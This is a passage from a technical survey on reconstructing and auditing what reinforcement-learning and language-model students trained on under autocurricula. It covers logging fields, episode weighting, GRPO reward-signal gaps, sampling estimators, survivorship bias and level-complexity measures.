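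Episodes also differ in length, because a practice task ends as soon as the student reaches the achievement, while the ordinary game continues. In tests of the finished agents from the main runs, an ordinary game lasted about 1,460 steps on average. If anchor episodes took 1,400 steps and practice episodes took 200, an anchor with 20% of the steps would account for only about 3% of the episodes. Depending on the question, the right figure could be the share of steps or the share of episodes, but the configured share doesn't give either.

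The program counts completed episodes only during the last 40 of each session's 100 updates, and it leaves out episodes that last a single step. These counts are meant for estimating success rates and are good enough for that, but they don't add up to the total exposure. The average of 0.2053 also leaves out the initial phase of 200 updates, about 1.3% of the run.

Despite these limits, the logs show differences between the three runs that the code could not, since the runs had the same code and settings and differed only in their random seeds. One version of the iron-pickaxe task appeared in a fairly similar number of sessions in each run (24, 29 and 34), but a task about entering the dungeon, the first floor below the surface, appeared in 7, 12 and 32. The dungeon task dropped out for good after session 21 in the first run, session 23 in the second and session 54 in the third. An auditor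 who had logs from only the first run would have underestimated the number of sessions in which the third student practised this task by a factor of more than four. The difference in steps could be larger or smaller.

The same dungeon task shows why a log needs to record more than each task's name. In the full method, this version of the task starts the student with credit for at least eight monsters already defeated on the surface. The researchers switched off such head starts in these three runs, but the task kept the same label.

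The main runs used head starts, but the session list doesn't record which one the student got. To create a head start, the program combines a stored summary of earlier progress, including the floor, the monsters defeated and the student's tools and materials, with a world from a prepared pool. It keeps at most 256 summaries per task and deletes the oldest. The summaries don't include the map or identify the world where the student made the progress. An auditor could learn from the session list that the student practised making a pickaxe in session 40, but not whether it started with most of the materials.

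The log should also record interruptions. One later run resumed from a checkpoint for its last three sessions. The researchers restored the student's weights and the stored progress, but restarted the random-number generators from the original seed. Regenerating the curriculum from that seed without a restart would produce different random choices after the checkpoint. In an older set of baseline runs, which trained only on the ordinary game, an automatic check rejected the final session because the student's choices had become too predictable, and the program restored the earlier weights. The curriculum runs had the same check. If it rejects a session, the log may list tasks that had no effect on the final student.

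### The fields that a sufficient record needs

Task lists often leave out the reward code. This code can change while the task description stays the same, as when OMNI-EPIC's language model rewrites a reward after a failure. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) shows that keeping the reward code can also help developers. In its system, language models design training stages for a humanoid robot by consulting a database of reward functions, randomisation settings, configuration files, results and user evaluations from earlier runs. With the database, 99% of the designs passed an automatic check and started training, compared with 38% without it. The database doesn't need to hold every simulated environment, since an auditor can sample environments from the saved randomisation settings.

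The table lists what an audit needs for each episode. Some fields, such as the task's content and parent, need saving only once per task.

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Task content, or seed plus generator version, with the starting state | Rebuild exactly what the student faced |
| Parent task, and the policy that training started from | Trace where the task came from and what the student had practised before |
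| Time of creation and of each use | Place the task in the run and match it to a version of the student |
| Selection probability | Correct statistically for missing records |
| Whether an update used the episode, and whether that update was kept | Leave out episodes played only for scoring, and sessions that the program later undid |
| Outcome: return, success and number of steps | Measure exposure and difficulty |
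| Version of the reward code | See which behaviour earned reward, and look for faults in the code |

This would not take much space. One full Anchor-and-Harvest run has 15,300 updates, each with 128 steps in 1,024 copies of the game, or about 2 billion steps in total. At an average of 100 steps per episode, that is 20 million episodes. Episodes are probably longer than that, so this estimate probably overstates the storage. Each episode would need about 50 bytes for the numbers in the table and perhaps another 100 for a summary of the student's head start, which comes to 3 gigabytes for the whole run. The roughly 200 task definitions would add 2 megabytes, even at 10 kilobytes each.

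Another 2 gigabytes would hold every action the student took, because the game has only 43 possible actions and each action taken fits in one byte. With the actions, the starting states and the game's random seeds, an auditor could replay any episode without running the student's neural network, as long as the game always behaves the same way given the same inputs. Saving the student's observations would take 2 terabytes at one kilobyte per step.

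For language models, the answers would take up most of the space. R-Zero's three rounds produce 24,000 candidate questions, which would take up 24 megabytes at one kilobyte each. The solver answers each question ten times before filtering, and those answers would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at 5 kilobytes each.

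## How is the training distribution reconstructed from partial records?

An auditor who has only some of the fields in that table can still estimate what a student trained on. The answer depends on what the auditor decides to count. For a kind of task c, such as mazes with more than 40 blocks, the share of the realised training distribution is

share(c) = Σ wᵢ · 1[task i is of kind c] / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over every episode i that was used to update the student's weights. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the episode's task is of kind c and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the weight that the auditor gives the episode. Before the formula can be used, someone has to sort the tasks into kinds, for example by clustering.

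Episodes that the program used only for scoring get a weight of zero, and there can be many of them. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. When one robot was trained with ACCEL for a billion steps, only 786 million updated the student.

### Three ways to weight an episode

The simplest choice is to give every episode a weight of 1. Another is to weight each episode by its number of steps, which can give a very different distribution. Maze B from the earlier example took twelve episodes and 1,400 steps. Suppose the student also played a nearly empty room twelve times, for 20 steps each. Maze B then makes up half of the training if we count episodes and 85% if we count steps.

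Episodes are the better unit for measuring how often the student faced a starting situation, and steps are better for measuring how long it practised there. The step counts have to come from the training run itself because, as Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out, a student's experience changes as its policy changes, even under domain randomisation, where the level frequencies stay fixed. An auditor who ran the finished student on maze B might measure 50 steps per episode, although the average during training was 117.

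In the robot benchmark, every visit to a level lasts the same number of steps, because a robot that falls starts again and continues until the time is up. Each level's share of visits therefore equals its share of steps. Counting episodes instead would overstate the share of the terrain where robots fell most often.

Neither count measures how much an episode changed the student. A third weighting uses the size of the episode's contribution to the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the student's parameters. Programs rarely save this for each episode, but in language-model training an auditor can work out part of it from the rewards.

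### Questions that give no reward signal

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), R-Zero's training method, an answer's advantage sets how strongly training favours or discourages it. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the average for its group of answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

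Here G is the number of answers. If all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, whether 1 or 0, the average equals that reward and every advantage is 0. So the rewards from questions that the model always solves or never solves don't change the weights.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives an exact formula for the cases in between. If k of the G answers are correct, the update equals a multiplier times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. With the advantage above, the multiplier is k(G − k)/G², which is the learnability p(1 − p) with the observed success rate k/G in place of p. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the multiplier to its square root, √(k(G − k))/G.

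The table applies the three weightings to an invented batch of four questions with eight answers each. Tokens, the fragments of text a model produces one at a time, replace steps.

| Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Share by answers | Share by tokens | Share by reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 of 8 | 300 | 25% | 15% | 70% |
| 1 of 8 | 600 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
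| 0 of 8 | 1,000 | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Half of the tokens went into a question that gave no reward signal. With division by the standard deviation, the middle two shares in the last column would be 60% and 40%. Both versions assume that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers differ by the same amount for every question. The shares are approximate because the real difference varies between questions and ordinary logs don't contain it.

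A list of sampled questions can therefore greatly overstate how many of them the model learned from. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses the log of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per question. In 59% of the 16,882 logged steps, the rewards within a group were all the same. This share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% near the end.

Two runs on the same questions can differ a hundredfold in how many groups of answers give a training signal. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests a small language model on grade-school word problems. With one prompt, 0.08% of the model's answers were correct. At that rate, about 40 of 6,400 groups of eight answers would contain a correct answer and so give a signal. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 5,100 groups would give a signal. Both group counts use the model's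 success rate before training, so they describe the start of a run better than its end.

The same problem affects safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that showed no learning, although each prompt came up about 80 times. The paper attributes this to identical rewards. The model had a safety instruction in its prompt and often refused a harmful request all eight times, which left GRPO with no difference to learn from. Eight unsafe answers with the same reward would have had the same effect. Training worked once the set grew to 1,000 prompts, which fits the explanation, but the paper doesn't report how many groups of eight had identical rewards. An auditor who saw only the list of prompts served would have counted about 2,400 rounds of safety training in a run that showed no learning.

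A question that gives no reward signal can still produce an update, because many GRPO runs include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and this penalty acts on every question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems the penalty dominated the updates, which mostly kept the model from drifting. The absence of a reward signal also depends on comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question, which Absolute Zero doesn't do.

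Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, counted exposure in this stricter way. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems, five times with different seeds, and counted only the steps on which a problem's eight answers earned different rewards. Problems that earlier research had labelled easy had an average of 5.26 such steps per run, those labelled learnable had 3.13, and those labelled unlearnable had 2.14. The unlearnable problems did improve, but at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Low exposure can't fully explain this slower improvement, since 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems examined had at least the average exposure of the learnable group and still improved slowly.

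If a log contains only each question's success rate p, an auditor can estimate how often its groups gave no signal:

P(all rewards equal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, the chance of no signal is 0.8% for a question the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one fixed model. With eight answers per problem, the formula predicts no signal for 44% of the problems. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded results gave 43%, so the formula works well when the success rates are known.

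But eight answers are too few to measure a success rate. A question that the model failed all eight times could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Chakma and colleagues looked at 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of their five runs. In 128 attempts per problem, they found at least one correct answer for 116 of them. They also tested problems twice to see whether the same ones would be labeled "hard", meaning a success rate of at most 10%. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap between the two sets of hard problems (those in both sets divided by those in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem. An audit that reports "20% of training went to hard questions" therefore needs to state how many attempts the labels are based on.

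### From complete logs and from probabilities

With a complete log, the auditor drops the episodes that didn't update the student, assigns the weights and adds them up. The result is exact, apart from mistakes in sorting the tasks.

Some programs save the probability of selecting each task but not the selections themselves. Summing the probabilities gives the expected exposure:

expected draws of kind c = Σ pₜ(c)

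variance = Σ pₜ(c) · (1 − pₜ(c))

Here pₜ(c) is the chance that draw t picks a task of kind c. Suppose a run makes 10,000 draws, and spiral mazes have a 1% chance on each of the first 5,000 and a 3% chance on each of the rest. The expected number of spiral mazes is 50 + 150 = 200. The variance is 195, so the standard deviation is 14 and the true number probably lies between about 173 and 227.

This calculation still works for an autocurriculum, as long as the program saved each probability just before the draw. An early draw changes the student and so changes later probabilities, but each saved probability already reflects everything that happened earlier. Whatever the history, the gap between the actual count and the sum of the probabilities changes by zero on average at the next draw, so the errors don't tend to build up in one direction.

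The saved figures must be the probabilities the program used, after any rounding or rescaling like that in Anchor-and-Harvest. The sum counts draws, so converting it to steps requires the average length of episodes of each kind at each stage of training.

Expected exposure is an unreliable guide to whether the student trained on a very rare kind of task. If the expected number of draws is 3, there is still about a 5% chance that the student never trained on that kind.

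A log may also contain only some of the episodes. If the program kept each one with a known probability, the auditor can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each surviving record by one divided by that probability. Suppose a program saved every failed episode but only one in ten successes, chosen at random, and the log shows 50 failures and 20 successes on icy tracks. The estimate is 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 episodes, with a standard error of about 42. Without the correction, failures would seem to make up 71% of the practice on ice instead of about 20%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists use this estimator when earlier finds influence where they look next, and recommends developing similar corrections for software testing.

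### Survivorship in archives and averages

Archives lose records in a less convenient way, since mastered levels tend to drop out. Consider an illustrative run with three phases of equal length. Mazes with locked doors make up 1% of training in the first phase, 30% in the second and none in the third, because the student has mastered them. Their true share is

(1% + 30% + 0%) / 3 = 10.3%

The final archive contains no locked doors, although the student spent a tenth of its practice on them. An auditor who treated the archive as a sample of the training levels would conclude that the student had never seen a locked door. This is survivorship bias, because the levels that remain differ systematically from those that were removed.

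Copies of the archive from other points in the run help, but their timing matters. If the archive's make-up roughly matched training at each moment, copies from the middle of each phase would show 1%, 30% and 0%, and their average would be right. Copies from the middle of only the first and third phases would average 0.5%.

In the robot benchmark, the final archive can contain at most 18% of the levels that ACCEL scored. Each round uses 256 levels and about 2.46 million steps, so the 214 million steps that ACCEL spent on scoring amount to 87 rounds, or about 22,000 levels. The archive holds 4,000. Many of the other levels were probably never used for training, but the final archive doesn't record which ones were.

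An auditor can correct for part of this loss by estimating how likely each level was to appear in a saved copy. Suppose the program saved a copy of the archive every 50 rounds. A maze that stayed in the archive for 100 rounds must appear in at least one copy, but a maze that stayed for 10 rounds had only a 20% chance. If the copies contain 100 mazes of the first kind and 20 of the second, dividing each count by the chance of appearing gives an estimate of 100 of each. The mazes that stayed for 10 rounds then make up half of the total instead of a sixth.

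The correction requires knowing how long levels stayed, and copies saved 50 rounds apart are too infrequent to measure this for short-lived levels. The developers could measure it by saving a copy every round for a short part of the run, though these times may change as the student improves. The correction also can't account for kinds of level that appear in none of the copies, because it only scales up the counts of those that do.

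The auditor can also use the scores and times of last play in each PLR copy to calculate the selection probabilities for the next draw, then interpolate them between copies to get a rough expected exposure. This works when the probabilities change slowly.

Running counters can have the same weakness as archives. Mishra's method, Prism, encourages its proposer to write questions on neglected topics. It sorts mathematics problems into 128 clusters and, after each batch, updates a counter for each cluster:

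new counter = 0.99 · old counter + 0.01 · questions in this batch

A question's influence on the counter halves every 69 batches, so the final value mostly reflects recent questions. But if the program saved the counters after every batch, an auditor could use the formula to calculate how many questions from each cluster were in each batch. For example, if a counter goes from 2.00 to 2.05, the batch contained (2.05 − 0.99 × 2.00) / 0.01 = 7 questions from that cluster. The proposer wrote these questions, but the solver may not have trained on all of them.

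Survivorship also distorts averages over time. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, problems that the model always solved or always failed dropped out of the training data, so the average reward late in training covered different problems than the average early on. Suppose a model masters 50 of 100 problems, which then drop out, and solves the other 50 at a rate of 30%. The logged average is 30%, although the model's success rate on the full set is 65%. Chakma and colleagues compared rates of improvement over the whole run instead of final rewards. Testing the model on the same fixed set at regular intervals would avoid this distortion but would require extra computation.

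### Sampling a log that is too long to read

A complete log can be too long to check by hand. A run with 10,000 rounds of 256 levels has 2.56 million level draws. A program can count the mazes with more than 40 blocks, but a person has to look at the levels to answer some questions, such as whether a terrain rewards the robot for running into people. For those questions, the auditor can check a random sample.

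Suppose that 3,000 randomly chosen records contain no instance of this hazardous kind. It could still be in the log. If it makes up a share q of all draws, the chance that n random records all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq)

This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the share is therefore 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 records, the bound is 0.1%, or about 2,560 draws. If the hazardous kind had been more common than that, more than 95% of such samples would have included it.

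So the log could still contain a lot of hazardous training even if a sample of 3,000 records is clean. A kind that occurred in only 100 draws has a share of 100/2,560,000, or about 0.004%. Under the rule, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs to check about 76,000 records, 3% of the whole log. At 30 seconds per record, that takes more than 600 hours, compared with 25 hours for 3,000 records.

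The calculation also assumes that the person recognises every hazardous level. If they overlook one in five, the bound for 3,000 clean records rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The bound applies to the share of draws, so a kind of level with unusually long episodes could take up a larger share of the steps.

The rule works for an autocurriculum, even though the training draws depended on one another, because the log is already finished and the auditor selects records from it at random. It would fail if the auditor read only the first 3,000 records of the run, which might all predate the curriculum's first hazardous level.

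### Kinds that nobody thought to look for

The rule of three concerns a kind that the auditor can name. To estimate how much of the log belongs to kinds that haven't turned up at all, the auditor can use the Good–Turing estimator, which, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample:

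P(next record is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a random sample of 200 records contains 90 corridors, 60 open rooms, 30 spirals, 15 mazes with two routes, and five other mazes, each the only one of its kind. The estimated share of draws that belong to kinds the auditor hasn't yet seen is 5/200, or 2.5%. In a log of 2.56 million draws, that would be about 64,000 draws.

This works because each of the 200 records can be treated as if it were new and compared with the other 199. Exactly five are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199, so 2.5% of the records would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. That is also a good guess for the chance that the next record will be of a new kind. The estimator requires no assumptions about how common the different kinds are. It can't be used to tell whether the 64,000 draws belong to one kind or to thousands, or whether any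 of them are hazardous. The result also depends on how a kind is defined, since finer categories produce more kinds that appear only once.

The method assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution. A random sample from a complete log roughly meets this assumption, but the training sequence itself does not. This matters if only the first part of the log survives or if the auditor wants to predict what further training would bring.

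Replay breaks the independence that the Good–Turing estimate assumes. If each exact maze counts as its own kind and the program replays every maze it trains on about a dozen times, hardly any maze appears only once. The estimate is therefore close to zero, even though the generator keeps producing mazes that the student has never seen. Good–Turing can work for some sequences in which each item depends on the one before, but *Just Wing It* (2024) describes the known conditions for this as restrictive.

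The distribution also changes as the student learns. Suppose the run with locked doors had had none in its first phase. A sample from that phase might suggest a 0.5% chance of meeting a new kind of task, just before one took over 30% of training.

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that expose bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats each type of program behaviour as a species and applies ecologists' methods for estimating how many remain undiscovered. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier successful ones, so the chance of encountering each species changes during the search. This made the estimates less accurate, mostly at the start, when discoveries came quickly, and less so as discoveries slowed. An autocurriculum may not settle in the same way, because even late in the run, one kind of level can become worth selecting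 once the student masters another.

Sampling within time strata makes such changes visible. The auditor divides the log into stretches, say ten of 256,000 draws each, and takes 300 random records from each. If none of the 3,000 records is hazardous, the upper bound on the hazardous share is still about 0.1% for the whole run, but it is 1% for any single stretch, since 3/300 = 0.01. The curriculum changes less within a stretch, so a Good–Turing estimate there describes a more stable distribution, and the auditor can see whether new kinds of task were still appearing at the end.

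Stratifying the sample also makes estimates of common kinds more precise. In the original locked-door example, a simple random sample of 300 records would estimate the true 10.3% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Taking 100 records from each phase would lower the error to 1.6. If a small first sample showed that locked doors were concentrated in the second phase, the auditor could lower it to 1.2 by taking 50, 200 and 50 records from the three phases. The auditor would then have to weight each phase by its true length, because the extra records from the second phase would otherwise inflate the estimate.

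If the log for one of the ten stretches is lost, the records from the other nine don't limit how many of its draws were hazardous. All of them could have been, so the upper bound on the share of hazardous draws in the run rises from 0.1% to just over 10%.

An auditor can also test the estimates against the log itself. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests measuring the effect of adaptive search during the search, by comparing predictions with what happens next. With a training log, the auditor can use the draws up to round 5,000 to estimate the chance that a draw belongs to a new kind, then check what share of the draws in the next thousand rounds did. If the estimate was 2% and the actual share was 15%, the curriculum was changing too fast for the method, and the auditor shouldn't use it to extrapolate beyond the surviving records.

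## How are generated levels measured?

You have to count the blocks in each maze to work out how much training went to mazes with more than 40 blocks. A program can easily measure levels with an explicit layout, such as mazes, terrains and physics puzzles, by reading the geometry from the file. The count doesn't show whether the student found those mazes hard, because that also depends on the student.

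### Measures of the level alone

The usual measures for a maze are the number of blocks and the length of the shortest path from start to goal. To find this length, a program labels the starting tile 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. If it runs out of tiles first, the goal is unreachable. For physics puzzles, a program can count parts, such as the shapes and joints in Kinetix. For terrain, it can average the steepness of each short stretch of ground.

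Anyone who has the layouts can calculate these measures years after the run and add new ones. However, small differences in how the measures are defined can change the results. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues that introduced robust PLR, the generator had a budget of 25 or 50 blocks, but placing a block on top of another changed nothing. Placing 50 blocks at random on the 169 available tiles fills about 43 of them on average, so an auditor who took the number from the settings would overestimate the block count.

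The same experiments gave unsolvable mazes a path length of 0, so the average reflects both how many mazes are solvable and how long their paths are. If 80% of the mazes are solvable and their paths average 20 tiles, the overall average is 16, and it stays at 16 if all the mazes later become solvable but their paths shrink to an average of 16 tiles. An auditor should therefore report the share of unsolvable mazes separately.

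Averages can also hide the shape of a terrain. A hill that climbs steadily by 1 metre every 10 metres has the same average steepness as a track that goes up and down by 10 centimetres every metre. A walking robot would practise quite different movements on the two.

### Measures that depend on the student

Success rate, learnability and estimates of regret depend on both the level and the student. The student might solve the same maze 5% of the time at round 1,000 and 95% at round 5,000. The student of round 1,000 no longer exists by the end of the run, so the training program has to log its success rate at the time.

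An auditor could estimate some past success rates by having saved copies of the student play the old levels again. The experiments in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* saved 50 checkpoints over 2 billion steps, or one every 40 million. The success rates between those checkpoints would still be unknown, and they may have changed a lot in 40 million steps.

Some scores need more than a checkpoint. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), one of the two usual estimates of regret, is

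MaxMC = (1/T) · Σ (R_max − V(oₜ))

where T is the number of steps in the episode, V(oₜ) is the student's value estimate at step t, and R_max is the best return that the student has ever had on the level. A checkpoint supplies V but not R_max, which may date from a much earlier version of the student.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends learnability to levels with more outcomes than success and failure. The score is the standard deviation of the student's returns on the level, multiplied by the height of a bell curve at the level's average return. The curve is centred on the average return across the archive. A level's score can therefore change when other levels enter or leave the archive, even if the student stays the same. To recalculate an old score, an auditor would need the checkpoint and the archive from when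 it was first calculated.

A measure that looks like a property of the levels may depend on the student. Jiang and colleagues also tracked "solved path length", the length of the shortest path through each maze the student solved. It can rise because the mazes get longer or because the student gets better at long ones. They also measured how far a program could compress the student's sequence of moves. A long run of "forward" compresses more than aimless wandering. The sequences became simpler during training under every method, including domain randomisation. Block counts and path lengths stayed constant under domain randomisation, so the change there came from the student.

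### Plotting the range of levels

Measuring one property at a time doesn't show which combinations occur. Expressive range analysis, a method from video-game design, plots two or more properties together. In 2010, Smith and Whitehead, in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, applied it to Launchpad, their generator of levels for two-dimensional platform games. The method has four steps:

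1. Choose measures that describe whole levels. These should be properties that emerge from the generator, since plotting its input settings would only give those settings back.
2. Generate a large number of levels and measure each one.
3. Plot the levels on a grid with one measure on each axis, and colour each cell by the number of levels in it.
4. Change the generator's settings and compare the plots.

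Smith and Whitehead measured the linearity and leniency of generated levels, with 10,000 levels in each plot. For linearity, they fitted a straight line through the midpoints of the platforms and averaged the distances from it. For leniency, they scored each obstacle by how easily it could harm the player, giving 1 to a gap or an enemy and −1 to a jump with no gap.

The plot showed far more nearly straight levels than the generator's developers expected. They traced this to a feature they had added late in development to make levels more repetitive, which made each component slightly more likely to appear again after its first use. Upward jumps therefore tended to follow upward jumps, which produced straight slopes. They wrote that they would never have noticed the effect without the analysis. This is encouraging for audits, because the analysis revealed a pattern that the people who wrote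 the code had not predicted.

*Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings* (2022) calls the method the most widely used of its kind and describes an extension that plots several measures in pairs. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) cautions that the result is only as useful as the chosen measures and that two-dimensional plots prevent a close look at how several measures interact.

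A cell in the plot may be empty because the generator can't make such levels, because they are rare, or because the combination is impossible. If none of 10,000 random levels falls in a cell, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the cell's share, so the generator may still make such levels occasionally. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) shows a plot of Super Mario scenes with areas that are empty because the measures depend on one another. Similarly, in the mazes of Jiang and colleagues, an empty room of 13 by 13 tiles can't have a shortest path longer than 24 moves, so no generator could fill the cell for zero blocks and a path of 40.

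### From the generator to the training levels

For an autocurriculum, a plot of the generator covers only the proposed levels. Smith and Whitehead also plotted the roughly 100 of their 10,000 levels that passed each of two quality tests. The levels that best fitted a straight line were, unsurprisingly, very linear, so that test narrowed the range. The levels with the right mix of components still covered a good range on both measures.

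An auditor can do the same with a training record, weighting each level by how much the student trained on it. Each phase of the run needs its own plot, since a single plot would blend early and late levels. This table gives invented figures for a maze run with three phases of equal length.

| Kind of maze | Generator | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 blocks, path up to 15 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
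| Up to 30 blocks, path over 15 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Over 30 blocks, path up to 15 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Over 30 blocks, path over 15 | 5% | 10% | 34% | 60% |
| Goal unreachable | 15% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Dividing a kind of maze's share of training by its share of the generator's output shows how strongly the curriculum favoured it. For crowded mazes with long paths, this ratio is 2 in the first phase and 12 in the third. They make up 35% of training over the whole run, a ratio of about 7, which does not show the sixfold increase between those phases.

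The ratio doesn't work for ACCEL, whose maze generator proposed only empty rooms. All of the generator's mazes would fall in a single column of its plot, at zero blocks, so computing the ratio for any crowded maze in training would mean dividing by zero. For a method like this, the auditor should also plot the edited levels before selection. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether crowded mazes became common because the edits kept adding blocks or because the curriculum selected them more often.

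### Complexity from random search

Jiang and colleagues used block counts and path lengths to compare two ways of finding hard mazes. PLR selects them from randomly generated mazes, while PAIRED trains a generator to design them. Random mazes don't become more complex during a run, so one might expect PAIRED to produce more complex mazes than PLR selects.

The random mazes stayed at average complexity, but those that PLR selected had significantly more blocks and longer paths, and the paths kept getting longer during training. PAIRED's mazes also became more complex, but slowly. In longer runs, they eventually matched the complexity that PLR's mazes had reached with a fraction of the student updates.

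Training on more complex levels did not always produce better students. With a budget of 25 blocks, PAIRED's mazes had more blocks and longer paths than those of domain randomisation. Yet after 250 million steps, its students had an average return of 0.2 on eight kinds of test maze, compared with 0.4 for domain randomisation and 0.6 for robust PLR. Block count and path length can also give different rankings of complexity. When the researchers added PLR's archives to PAIRED, the resulting mazes had more blocks than PAIRED's but shorter paths.

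In car racing, PAIRED's tracks became simpler over time because its generator found easy tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the main student. The main student averaged a return of 19 on the replicas of Formula 1 tracks, compared with 341 for domain randomisation. The developers could have noticed the problem early by logging track complexity.

### Regret estimates that follow success

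Student-relative scores have their own problems. *No Regrets* tested whether the usual estimates of regret identify levels that a student can still learn from. It used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using distance sensors. The best student from the paper's PLR runs with MaxMC played randomly generated levels, and the researchers selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The student then played ten parallel copies of each selected level, for 512 steps per copy, and the researchers compared the scores with the success rates.

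If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises. The two usual estimates rose with it instead, with correlations of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for positive value loss, which averages the positive errors in the value estimate. The original PLR score, which averages errors in both directions, had a correlation of only 0.07 with success rate. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability, and positive value loss had a weak one.

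The paper suggests that poor value estimates are the cause, since the robot sees little of its surroundings. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose the student can't tell levels apart and predicts a return of 0.6 everywhere. On a level that it always solves, the best return so far is 1, so MaxMC is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The score is the same on a level that it solves half the time, because the best return is also 1. On a level that it has never solved, the best return is 0, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. MaxMC then separates levels that the student has solved at least once from those it hasn't, but not mastered levels from half-learned ones.

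The correlations come from one student in one simulator, and from levels chosen to cover all success rates evenly, which the levels in an archive wouldn't. The paper therefore also measured the levels in the archives and averaged the results over training and three runs. The last row of the table shows Sampling For Learnability (SFL), the paper's own method. By default, SFL has the student play 5,000 random levels at regular intervals and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p).

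| Method and score | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The mean success rates alone would be misleading. If every level in the archive of PLR with MaxMC had a success rate of 0.84, the mean learnability would be 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13. It was actually 0.02, so the student must have nearly always solved most of the levels and almost never solved most of the others. An auditor who logged only the mean success rate would have pictured an archive of fairly easy levels with some room for improvement.

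These results also complicate the use of archives as evidence, because the archives were full of levels that the student had mastered, which PLR is supposed to drop. Before correcting for missing levels, an auditor should check the success rates to see which levels the program actually dropped.

### When a stable measure hides a change

*No Regrets* also compared the layouts. SFL's students were much more robust than PLR's in JaxNav, but the levels in SFL's archive had only slightly fewer walls and slightly longer paths than those in PLR's, though considerably more of them were solvable. When the researchers looked at individual levels, they found that those with high learnability involved a lot of turning and careful steering around obstacles, which neither wall count nor path length captured. ACCEL's levels tended to have the most walls but needed little complicated manoeuvring.

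How informative a measure is depends on the environment. According to the paper, difficulty in grid mazes, where the student moves one tile at a time, is closely linked to the number of walls. The JaxNav robot has to control its speed and turning, so a level with few walls can still be hard. In a third environment, where each task is a set of game rules and a goal, the number of rules did distinguish the methods. SFL's tasks had fewer rules than average throughout training, while PLR's started at the average and then became simpler.

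A success rate can be just as stable while the levels change. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes code for new levels of the survival game Craftax. The average success rate on the training levels stayed near 0.5 from iteration 15 to iteration 100. Over that time, the task changed from making iron armour with workstations already built, to making it among more monsters, to descending to the second floor of the dungeon. This stability is expected because the method favours levels with high learnability, which tends to keep success near one half whatever the levels contain.

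Luck can also keep the success rate at one half. If a hidden coin flip decides whether a door opens, learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 even though the student has nothing left to learn. The Craftax paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests also scoring how fast the success rate changes. An auditor could do the same if the log keeps old success rates instead of overwriting them.

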